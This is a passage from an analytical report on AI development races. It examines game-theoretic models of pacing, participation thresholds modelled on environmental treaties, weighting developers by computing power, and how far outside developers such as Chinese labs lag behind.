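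The weakness of this plan is that developers who reached the closing periods after a breach would all be better off forgiving it than racing into disaster, and a cheater might count on being forgiven. Even so, the example shows that the last-round objection is strongest if developers expect the final stretch to be lucrative and fairly safe. If they expect it to be so dangerous that each would hold back as long as the others did, knowing that the race will end does not undermine restraint.

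People also cooperate in long games with a known end more often than the theory predicts. Fudenberg and Maskin develop one explanation, which is that players are not sure their opponents are purely self-interested. Even a small chance that a rival will keep a promise against its own interest can give a player reason to keep its own promise. But the argument can support almost any outcome, depending on the kind of irrationality one assumes, so it offers little guidance for designing an agreement.

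Fernández Domingos and Han tested conditional behaviour in a race that does have a winner, using an experiment and an evolutionary model in which more profitable strategies spread. In the model, when the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, players that always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy began with Unsafe and then responded to the rival's last move. At 90%, the best strategy also responded to the rival but began with Safe. These results assume that players switch readily to more profitable strategies. Behaviour was much more random in the version of the model that best matched people's choices, so the model is only weak evidence that people would come to adopt the conditional strategies.

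### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyse a race with no finishing line, in which two firms compete until a disaster ends the race for both. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents how far alignment research and institutions have progressed, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

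There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pausing does not remove this hazard immediately, because the dangerous model still exists. The hazard lasts until the threshold rises to the more capable firm's level.

Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If two firms race side by side, their profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*. If they keep pace with the threshold instead, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and they run no risk.

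Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current profit is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both firms race for ever from the threshold, and 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace. Pacing is at least as good when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and joint racing makes profits grow by 0.10 a year, the firms give up 0.05 a year. They prefer joint pacing if the hazard is at least 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

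That comparison of two outcomes does not yet establish that either firm would keep pacing if it could gain by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on past conduct. It has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, these are 0.05 and 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
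|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.10 | No | Yes |

Below the lower cutoff, a firm can always break away and race. Since no rival can go faster, it earns at least as much as it would under joint racing and faces no more danger. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, no promise to pace can hold. The hazard in this region can still be substantial. At 0.04 a year, the firms race even though racing gives them a 33% chance of disaster within ten years.

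The upper cutoff is higher because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A leader that drops to the pace of safety gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own profit growth. If its rival slows too, the leader recovers part of this loss because the rival no longer reduces its profits as quickly. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to make joint restraint worthwhile but too small to make a leader slow down for a rival that will race regardless. The firms can end up either pacing safely or racing, which at a hazard of 0.07 means a 50% chance of disaster within ten years. Trying restraint can still cost little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader that slowed until a rival that never slowed caught up, and then resumed racing, earned only about 1.5% less than one that raced throughout.

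Above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down even if its rival always raced.

The pacing strategy also covers cases where the firms are not level with each other or with the threshold. A trailing firm races to catch up, and the leader usually waits for it, provided safety is not too far behind. If the firms are level but above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, provided the wait is short enough. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a hazard of 0.07, the longest worthwhile wait in the example is about 20 months. If safety research needs longer than that, both firms would rather race for ever. An agreement that could hold today might therefore become impossible if the developers first race for another year or two.

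The hazard needed for restraint also depends heavily on how profitable racing is. If racing would let both firms double their profits every year, the lower cutoff at the same *g* would be about 0.35, or a 29% chance of disaster in the first year. The model requires *r* to exceed *α* − *β*, so the discount rate would also have to be very high. Firms that expect such growth may believe AI is very dangerous and still have no commercial reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so firms whose managers also care about other people would be easier to restrain.

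When the hazard rises as the frontier moves further past the threshold, the theorem uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Patience then favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. With a constant hazard, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

### What threats can add

Firms can also remember who broke a promise, so Fudenberg and Koh examined all subgame-perfect equilibria. In these equilibria, strategies can depend on the whole history, but firms can make only threats they would carry out.

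Threats cannot sustain permanent joint pacing below the lower cutoff, because a firm can always secure the value of racing. If firms start level at the threshold and discount the future enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome below that cutoff. That second result requires the discount rate plus the hazard to exceed 0.5 a year when *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, so it does not cover firms with ordinary discount rates.

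They also found an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying partly on its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster. An outcome with too much danger would give the firm less than this minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The limit applies if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate exceeds *α*.

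If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger sustains permanent joint pacing exactly when every firm values it at least as much as joint racing. This comparison of payoffs is the equilibrium condition because each firm sees a breach immediately. The five-developer formula gives the same answer when *L* is zero, because *δ*ᴸ is then 1 and cheating is not worthwhile however impatient a developer is. The grim-trigger result also holds when the firms' profits differ, in which case the agreement depends on the firm with the most to gain from racing.

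### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers keep new models in-house before releasing them, so a rival may notice a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Only deployment reveals the model to rivals, earns money or creates danger. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

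Between the two cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which joint pacing can survive. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 0.15, their formula gives:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows joint pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 1.0 years |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.07 | 4.7 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any lag |

These limits look generous because profits in the example grow slowly. If the growth, hazard and discount rates were all ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long. A hazard of 0.7 a year would then allow a lag of about five and a half months, and a hazard of 0.55 only about five weeks. For very fast-growing companies, a few months of secrecy could determine whether restraint lasts.

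If the firms start level, it remains an equilibrium for both to race, whatever the lag, because neither can make the frontier safer by slowing down alone. Openness about internal models therefore makes pacing possible in more cases but does not ensure that the firms choose it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing, employee-like access to a developer, though this costs money.

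The model probably understates the problem of secrecy because it treats an AI system as harmless and useless until release. A real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so a secret lead could grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*, and the system could cause a disaster before anyone outside knew it existed.

### What two firms and steady safety progress leave out

With only two firms, each knows exactly whose restraint it should get in return for its own. In a group of five, a firm that slows down has to consider four possible cheats, and the group may disagree about whether one firm's breach should end the agreement. The two firms also have the same maximum speed. A leader will wait for a follower partly because the follower can catch up but can never overtake a leader that is racing. A company with better chips or researchers could overtake even a racing leader, and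 a leader that expected this would have less reason to wait.

The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed rate may matter even more. If safety research needs more capable models to study, as Amodei thought it did in 2023, restraint could slow that research. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the lower cutoff in the example would rise from 0.05 to 0.08, and firms facing a hazard of 0.07 could no longer sustain pacing. But if developers moved researchers and computing power from capabilities to safety, *g* would rise and pacing would become easier. Each developer would be tempted to leave that work to the others, since everyone benefits from a higher threshold.

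Nor does the model answer the last-round objection. Nobody can win, so a cheater must always fear its rival's future progress. A firm that expected a decisive victory would have no such fear. (Their companion model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, makes stopping irreversible instead.)

### When waiting brings knowledge

Restraint can sometimes survive in a race that somebody will win, even if nobody threatens to punish anyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyses two states competing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance at the end of every period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy without any danger.

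The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. The race ends when a state wins or a disaster happens. States base their choices on their current knowledge, not on each other's past conduct, so they hold back only because a later attempt could be safer.

Suppose both states are at the middle level, and deploying the weaker version has a probability *s* of ending the race, including a probability *d* of disaster. If both wait until one reaches the top level, each has an even chance of winning and expects −*e*/2. Deploying now removes that expected loss with probability *s* but adds an expected cost of *d*. Waiting is therefore at least as good when *es* ≤ 2*d*. If *s* is 10% and *d* is 1%, they wait as long as enmity (*e*) is at most 0.2. If enmity is higher, they deploy now, even though they know the technology would eventually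 become safe if they waited.

Progress on safety can raise the overall risk of disaster in this model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, a state that deploys its most capable version before reaching the top level runs a fixed risk of disaster. When that risk is just above 20%, the safest equilibrium is for both states to wait while one is ahead and to use only the weaker version if they draw level. When it is just below 17%, both states always deploy their most capable version immediately. If one state is ahead at the start, working through the example gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4% in the first case and about 18% in the second, because the safety improvement makes recklessness worthwhile. Once the states are deploying their most capable versions, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

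This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, because the two models involve different kinds of progress. A higher *g* raises the speed at which firms can develop without danger, while a lower hazard makes it less dangerous to exceed that speed. In the two-firm example, cutting the hazard from 0.07 to 0.04 would make permanent pacing impossible, and firms that had been pacing safely would start to race. Developers who want an agreement to last should therefore be careful about safety work that only makes a breach less dangerous.

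The effect of letting a laggard catch up also depends on enmity. Stafford and colleagues found that a state that is behind will gamble if it badly wants to win and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of success. Catching up makes such a state more cautious, because it can then achieve the same performance at less risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of success, it waits while it is behind and becomes more dangerous when it catches up. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so actual rivals could act less safely. A limit that freezes every developer in its current position would give a bitter and capable laggard a strong reason to break it, whereas a less hostile laggard might be safest if it stays behind.

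## Setting how many developers must take part

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company can slow itself but not its rivals. A participation threshold lets a company sign an agreement without slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has two firms, the threshold has to be two. With five developers, several thresholds are possible, and the choice among them changes what each developer gains by signing.

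### Three, four or five members

Suppose for now that members of the agreement always comply and that outsiders race. With *k* members in the five-developer example, each member gives up 3 and gains *k* from the members' restraint, for a net of *k* − 3. An outsider gives up nothing and gets *k*.

| Threshold, if exactly that many sign | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together get |
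|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | (no outsiders) | 10 |

With a threshold of three, each member gives up 3 and gets 3 back. This leaves members no better or worse off than if everyone had raced, so they have no reason to sign.

With a threshold of four, each of the four members gets 1. If one leaves, the limits lapse, everyone races and it gets 0. The outsider gets 4 and would get only 2 by joining. Once four have signed, no developer gains by changing its decision alone, but each would rather be the outsider. If they all decide simultaneously and cannot agree on who stays out, there is an equilibrium in which each signs with a probability of two thirds. The limits then take effect only 46% of the time, and each developer can expect about 0.8, less than the 1 a member gets when exactly four sign.

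The prisoner's dilemma about racing has become a game of Chicken about signing. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) describes this change for treaties in general. If the developers decide in turn, the first refuses and the other four sign, so a developer gains by refusing early and convincingly.

With a threshold of five, a developer gets 2 if all five sign and 0 otherwise. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, so a developer does not have to predict what its rivals will do. But any one developer can block the agreement. If each has an independent 90% chance of being willing to sign, there is only a 59% chance that all five are willing, compared with a 92% chance that at least four are.

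A refusal also gives the other four developers a reason to lower the threshold. They would each get 0 by insisting on five members but 1 by lowering the threshold to four. A developer that expects them to lower it will refuse, because it would get 4 by staying out. So a threshold of five works only if the fifth developer believes the others would go back to racing without it.

That belief is easy to justify in the all-or-nothing version of the example, where a single racer destroys the whole benefit of restraint. Four members would then each lose 3 and gain nothing, so they would never go ahead without the fifth, and a threshold of four would be worse than no agreement.

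### What a smaller agreement does to compliance

Members may also cheat in secret. In a four-member agreement, a cheater gets 3 from the restraint of the other three, while a member that complies gets 1. Suppose again that the others discover the breach after *L* periods and everyone then races forever. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 1 ≥ 3(1 − *δ*ᴸ), or *δ*ᴸ ≥ ⅔. With five members, the threshold was only ½. For *k* members, it is 2/(*k* − 1).

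A lower threshold makes an agreement easier to start but harder to keep. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the members of a five-member agreement must notice a breach within about 6.5 months, those of a four-member agreement within about 3.8 months, and those of a three-member agreement at once. A lower threshold also leaves each member with a gain of 1 instead of 2 from which to pay for inspections.

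Barrett argues that once a treaty gives countries enough reason not to leave, they need no further reason to comply, since the worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do after leaving. This holds if everyone sees the cheating immediately. In the four-member agreement, a developer that leaves openly gets 0, but one that cheats secretly gets 3 until the others find out. AI developers who can hide their work therefore need a reason to comply as well as a reason to join. Barrett (2008) later argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a new climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance.

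The condition above also assumes that a breach ends the agreement. Suppose instead that all five sign under a threshold of four, and the limits continue as long as four members remain. A member that leaves, openly or after the others have caught it cheating, gets 4 in every period because the other four keep to the limits. The designer therefore has to choose a second number, the membership below which the limits lapse, and should not simply copy the number needed to start them.

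Some treaties set a minimum number of members. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a desert locust agreement between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan. The agreement ends if membership falls below three, unless the last two members choose to continue and FAO's governing conference approves. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, which had four parties, was harsher. If one party broke the ban on hunting seals at sea and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. Since all four were better off with the treaty, each had a strong reason to comply. By contrast, a plant protection agreement with 22 signatories lapses only when fewer than three remain, so a single departure is very unlikely to end it.

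### Why stable agreements can be small

Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* notes that an agreement must also be profitable. An agreement with four members and a threshold of four meets all three conditions. With five members and the same threshold, it is not internally stable, because any one member could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by leaving.

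A group can have a threshold even if nobody writes one down. In one of Barrett's models, the members of a treaty decide jointly and restrain themselves only if this benefits them as a group. If one developer's restraint costs it *c* and benefits every developer by *d*, a group of *k* gains from restraint when *dk* is greater than *c*. The stable number of members is therefore the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which is four with the usual costs and benefits. A fifth developer stays out because it knows that the other four will find restraint worthwhile anyway.

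This leads to Barrett's most discouraging result, that fewer parties may take part when there is more to gain from cooperation. In the next table, the cost of restraint stays at 3 and its benefit varies. The gains are totals for all five developers, including those outside the agreement.

| Benefit of one developer's restraint to each developer | Possible gain if all five restrain themselves | Stable number of members | Gain actually achieved |
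|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 14 |

When the benefit is 0.7, four developers would lose by restraining themselves without the fifth. Each of the five knows that its departure would end the agreement, so all five stay. When the benefit is 2, two developers gain from restraint even if the others don't join, so the other three stay out. The smaller agreement still produces a larger total gain (14 units compared with 2.5), but this is 21 units less than if all five took part.

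The original argument comes from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), which used two kinds of model and found that treaties can do little to improve on uncoordinated behaviour when many countries share a resource. In a worked example from the FAO, ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut, and only three sign a treaty. Each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200, while a fourth country would get only 5,600 if it joined. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible improvement.

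Frontier AI has few developers, which helps, but no fixed number counts as few. Barrett's 1998 paper shows that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on one problem, while 150 can be few enough on another. In his model, two parties can always sustain full cooperation. With the usual payoffs, five developers are one more than can sustain it.

Repeating the game does not remove this limit if the parties can renegotiate. After a breach, all five developers would be better off restarting the agreement than carrying out the grim trigger, which makes that threat less believable. Barrett studied a punishment in which the cheater returns to restraint while the others race for a period. In the five-developer example, the other four would get 1 each during that period but 2 each if they forgave the cheater at once. With only four members, the other three would get 1 each either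 way, so they would have no reason to forgive early. FAO found the same pattern in a different repeated model. In one set of examples, the largest group that could sustain full cooperation grew from 67 to 102 countries as the gains from cooperating fell by more than half.

These results come from models of states. Barrett cautions against extending them to companies, which can enforce a lawful contract in court and may be unable to negotiate openly if their cooperation is illegal. If developers could not lawfully meet, they would find it harder to renegotiate after a breach, which would make the threat to resume racing more believable, but they would also find it harder to reach an initial agreement.

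Agreements that require less of each member may attract more members. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members cooperate only partially and find that membership can start small and grow large. They also find a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. But a designer cannot count on lower requirements to attract more members. In the five-developer example, halving the restraint required of each member would halve both its cost and its benefit, leaving the stable number of members at four.

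### Letting the parties choose the number

The parties usually negotiate the threshold themselves, and those who hope to stay outside also have a say. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, modelled this in three stages, in which countries set the minimum number of members, decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In equilibrium, some countries form a coalition that depends on the threshold, and the rest stay out. This explains why countries that don't intend to sign often support a threshold.

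If each of the five developers is equally likely to end up as the outsider, all would vote for a threshold of five for similar reasons. A threshold of four is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 to each of them, while a threshold of five is worth 2. But a developer that is sure it can stay outside prefers four, because it would get a payoff of 4 instead of 2. It would also prefer four to no agreement, which would give it 0. When a developer presses for a lower threshold, the others should therefore ask whether it will commit to joining.

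*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested such rules in an experiment. The theory predicted that players would vote for the coalition size that was best for the group, and that this coalition would form. Voting worked very well when the best outcome needed every player. When it needed only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, possibly because they resented free riders. Managers of an AI company might also turn down a gain of 1 if signing would give a rival 4. In the usual example, the total is highest when all five developers take part, which is closer to the case where voting worked.

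### Counting shares as well as signatures

Since real developers differ in size, four signatories could account for nearly all frontier development or very little of it. Two environmental treaties deal with this by setting a minimum share as well as a minimum number of parties.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was due to take effect on 1 January 1989, but UNEP's *Article 16* required at least 11 states or regional organisations, representing at least two thirds of estimated global consumption of the chemicals in 1986, to ratify it first. The *Paris Agreement* (2015) on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions had joined. WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle* reported that it met both conditions when the European Union and several of its members joined,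 bringing the total to 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions.

The minimum share prevents many small parties from starting an agreement that would barely affect the problem, and the minimum number prevents a few large ones from starting it alone. A minimum share also allows parties with a large enough combined share to block the agreement by staying out. Countries with more than a third of consumption could have kept the Montreal Protocol from taking effect, as could countries with more than 45% of emissions for the Paris Agreement.

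It is less clear that the thresholds persuaded countries to join. The Paris Agreement has 191 parties, more than three times the minimum, and the later ones were not needed to bring it into force. Barrett notes that most treaties exceed their minimum and suggests that the clause usually helps countries coordinate but does not deter free riders. The Montreal Protocol had other advantages besides its threshold. FAO cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the United States would gain $1.37 trillion by carrying out the protocol's terms on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. On those figures, it would have wanted to act even if nobody else had. Barrett credits the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members for deterring free riders. The protocol is therefore a useful model for drafting a threshold but weak evidence that a threshold alone can solve a prisoner's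 dilemma.

### Deciding which AI developers count

A simple count of signatures suits some agreements about AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by the Council's member states, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its principles, which countries apply in their own law, can be useful wherever a country adopts them. But an agreement to restrain frontier development would achieve almost nothing if its first five members had no frontier developers.

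Counting companies also requires deciding which ones are developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks list Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, among the signatories of the White House accord. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, in its table of major frontier laboratories. If an agreement took effect only when every company in that table joined, Black Forest Labs could block it, even though its own work adds little to the dangers the agreement addresses.

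Weighting by computing power avoids some of these problems. Suppose that five developers control 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the total. If the agreement takes effect once any four developers join, it could bind the four smaller ones without the largest. If it takes effect only when developers with 85% of computing power join, it needs all of the three largest, since each has more than the 15% that may stay out. The two smallest could not block it, even together. At a threshold of 75%, only the largest developer is indispensable.

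Computing power is also fairly easy to count. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, in which each side declares its computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. But the figures go out of date quickly. If installed computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, three quarters of it will be less than a year old. A fixed base year would therefore work less well than it did for the Montreal Protocol, which used consumption in 1986 and so prevented countries from changing their weight during ratification.

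Better algorithms cause a further problem, because a company too small to count when the parties sign could soon matter a great deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's best models in two years with a ninth of the operations.

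Weighting by capability captures the companies at the frontier now but misses those that could get there quickly. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped follower from a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A sensible weight would therefore combine capability and computing power. A designer could also simply require participation from every developer able to reach the frontier within a stated time.

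The parties can instead name the members that must take part. The 2025 proposal centres its coalition on the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and all NATO members sign, while much less capable states may stay out at first and face pressure to join. Naming governments shortens the list, because one signature can cover every developer in a country if its government makes them comply. Naming individual companies makes the requirement clear, but it gives each named company a veto and shows every other company that the agreement can start without it.

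It may still be worth giving a reluctant developer a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints* (Macé and Treibich, 2017) studies how international unions should weight votes when countries can refuse to take part. If efficiency were the only concern, countries would get votes in proportion to their stakes. To keep everyone in, however, the union should give extra weight to the countries with the least incentive to participate, and a veto may help when nobody can enforce the union's decisions. For AI developers, this could mean giving a company that expects to do well from racing more influence over later changes to the limits than its size would justify.

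### When a new developer reaches the frontier

The list of developers will change, whatever the parties choose. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot were all founded between 2021 and 2023. More competitors also increase the pressure to race. With Gan's inputs for three labs, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Adding a fourth lab, with the same inputs, would raise that minimum to about 12.3 points. Total risk also rises in Gan's calibrated cases as labs are added, even though each lab may devote a smaller share of its computing power to research.

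Suppose all five developers have signed and a sixth, equal to them, arrives. The members still get 2 each. The newcomer gets 5 by racing and would get 3 by joining, so it stays out, even though its joining would give each existing member an extra 1. The members could require every frontier developer, including new ones, to take part, and threaten to resume racing if the newcomer refuses. But each member would lose 2 by carrying out the threat, and the newcomer may not believe it. In the all-or-nothing version, the newcomer's racing would take each member from 2 to −3, so the members would have to resume racing regardless of the agreement's terms.

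An agreement that requires its members to hold a minimum share of computing power can end without anyone breaking a promise. If a newcomer adds computing power equal to 15% of the members' total, the members' share falls from 100% to 87%. An agreement that lapses below 90% would then end automatically, even if every member still wanted it. A company outside the agreement could also cause this by growing.

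One way to avoid this is to make continuation the default and let a large majority end it. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* similarly scheduled a 50% cut in certain chemicals that would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. AI developers could recount their shares at fixed intervals and, when a newcomer arrives, keep the limits in place unless a weighted majority votes to suspend them. That protects the agreement from accidental collapse, but it also reassures the newcomer that the others will probably keep to the limits even if it doesn't join.

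### Signs that the threshold is wrong

If the threshold is too low, developers that publicly favour restraint will tend to wait for others to sign. Members will gain little from the agreement, and may ask for exemptions or object to the cost of inspections as soon as an outsider starts winning their customers. If a large member can leave and the limits continue as before, that also suggests the threshold is too low, because other members will see that they can leave too.

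If the threshold is too high, a single developer whose restraint would make little difference can keep the limits from taking effect, even after most of the important developers have signed. That holdout may win a concession, and others may then reopen their own terms. The signatories may also start discussing whether to go ahead with fewer members, which gives the holdout another reason to wait.

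Early enthusiasm is hard to interpret. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. An endorsement does not oblige a company to slow down, so these endorsements do not show that a threshold of four developers would be easy to meet. Even quick ratification may only mean that the terms require little. A better test is whether members have changed plans they would otherwise have carried out.

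Others can learn more from a developer's refusal to sign when the agreement takes effect only if every developer signs. A developer that wants joint restraint then loses nothing by signing, since the limits cannot bind it until all its rivals have signed. If it still refuses, it may prefer racing, distrust the checks on compliance, want better terms or expect the others to lower the threshold. The others can test whether it expects a lower threshold by publicly committing not to go ahead without that developer, but only if they would rather race than continue as a smaller group.

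## Allowing for developers who stay outside

An agreement that takes effect without every developer leaves at least one free to race. Members that are well ahead can hold back for a while before an outsider catches up. How long they have depends on where the outsider's progress comes from, because an outsider that mostly copies the members will slow down when they do.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

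In the two-country model, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research adds *a* units of capability a month. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. With a gap of *G*, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* a month. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. It draws level after

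(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the leader and the follower have both been advancing one unit a month, with the follower six units, or six months, behind. If 0.2 of the follower's monthly unit comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the leader then halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. It would need only six if the whole unit came from its own research.

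The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project's judgment and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. In the full model, where growing computing power and better AI speed up research, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply a share of about 81% at the start. Nobody has measured that share, and the answer is sensitive to it.

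| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Months needed to catch a halted leader from six months behind |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

### Slowing down instead of halting

Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The distinction matters a great deal here. If the leader keeps moving at a steady pace *v*, the gap tends towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, so a leader that at least matches the follower's own research is never overtaken. With the numbers from the simple example:

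| Leader's pace, compared with before | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | The follower draws level after 12 months |
| 10% | The follower draws level after about 16.5 months |
| 20% | The follower never quite draws level, but the gap shrinks towards nothing |
| 50% | The gap settles at 2.25 units, which would take the follower about 7 months to close if the leader then halted |

The minimum pace is low in the full model too. A leader that spends 0.85% of its computing power on capability research, instead of 50%, finishes the takeoff period just ahead of the follower, after 47 months. But in Gan's other model, three labs with no foreign rival would do best by spending only 0.06%. At that share, a racing follower would overtake them after about 14 months, so an outsider can rule out the limit that the members would otherwise choose.

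Staying ahead also doesn't guarantee safety, because the outsider's own systems can cause a disaster. The next table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. In the last column, the other country continues to the end of the period.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to the end |
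|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 5% on safety | 72% | 72% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The slowest policy that keeps the lead is far from the safest, because it gives the follower almost four years to build dangerous systems. The risk ceiling is worse than racing because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, and lets the follower catch up. All these figures depend on the assumed 75% risk from full-speed development by the leader alone, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than any single number. In that comparison, restraint by the leader achieves much less if nothing stops the outsider afterwards.

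### How far ahead the American companies are

Amodei argues that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how much democracies can slow down. If democracies slow by more than that lead, he wrote in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others used the same worry to argue against slowing down at all.

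Gan's formula suggests that Amodei's limit is too strict when the follower depends on diffusion, since a leader that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a Substack essay, predicts a similar effect on open models from the rest of the world, but describes this as speculation. It adds that American labs could keep their lead by slowing public releases more than internal progress. Slower releases would reduce diffusion, but they would also hide members' models from one another, which makes joint pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

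*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the best current measurement of the lead, covering models whose weights anyone can download. Raschka took each model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

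Other estimates are closer together than they sound, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's figure of four months. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported Stanford's view that the gap had almost closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% of performance. On Raschka's index, Kimi scores about 8% below the leading model, which is the same gap as the 93 days.

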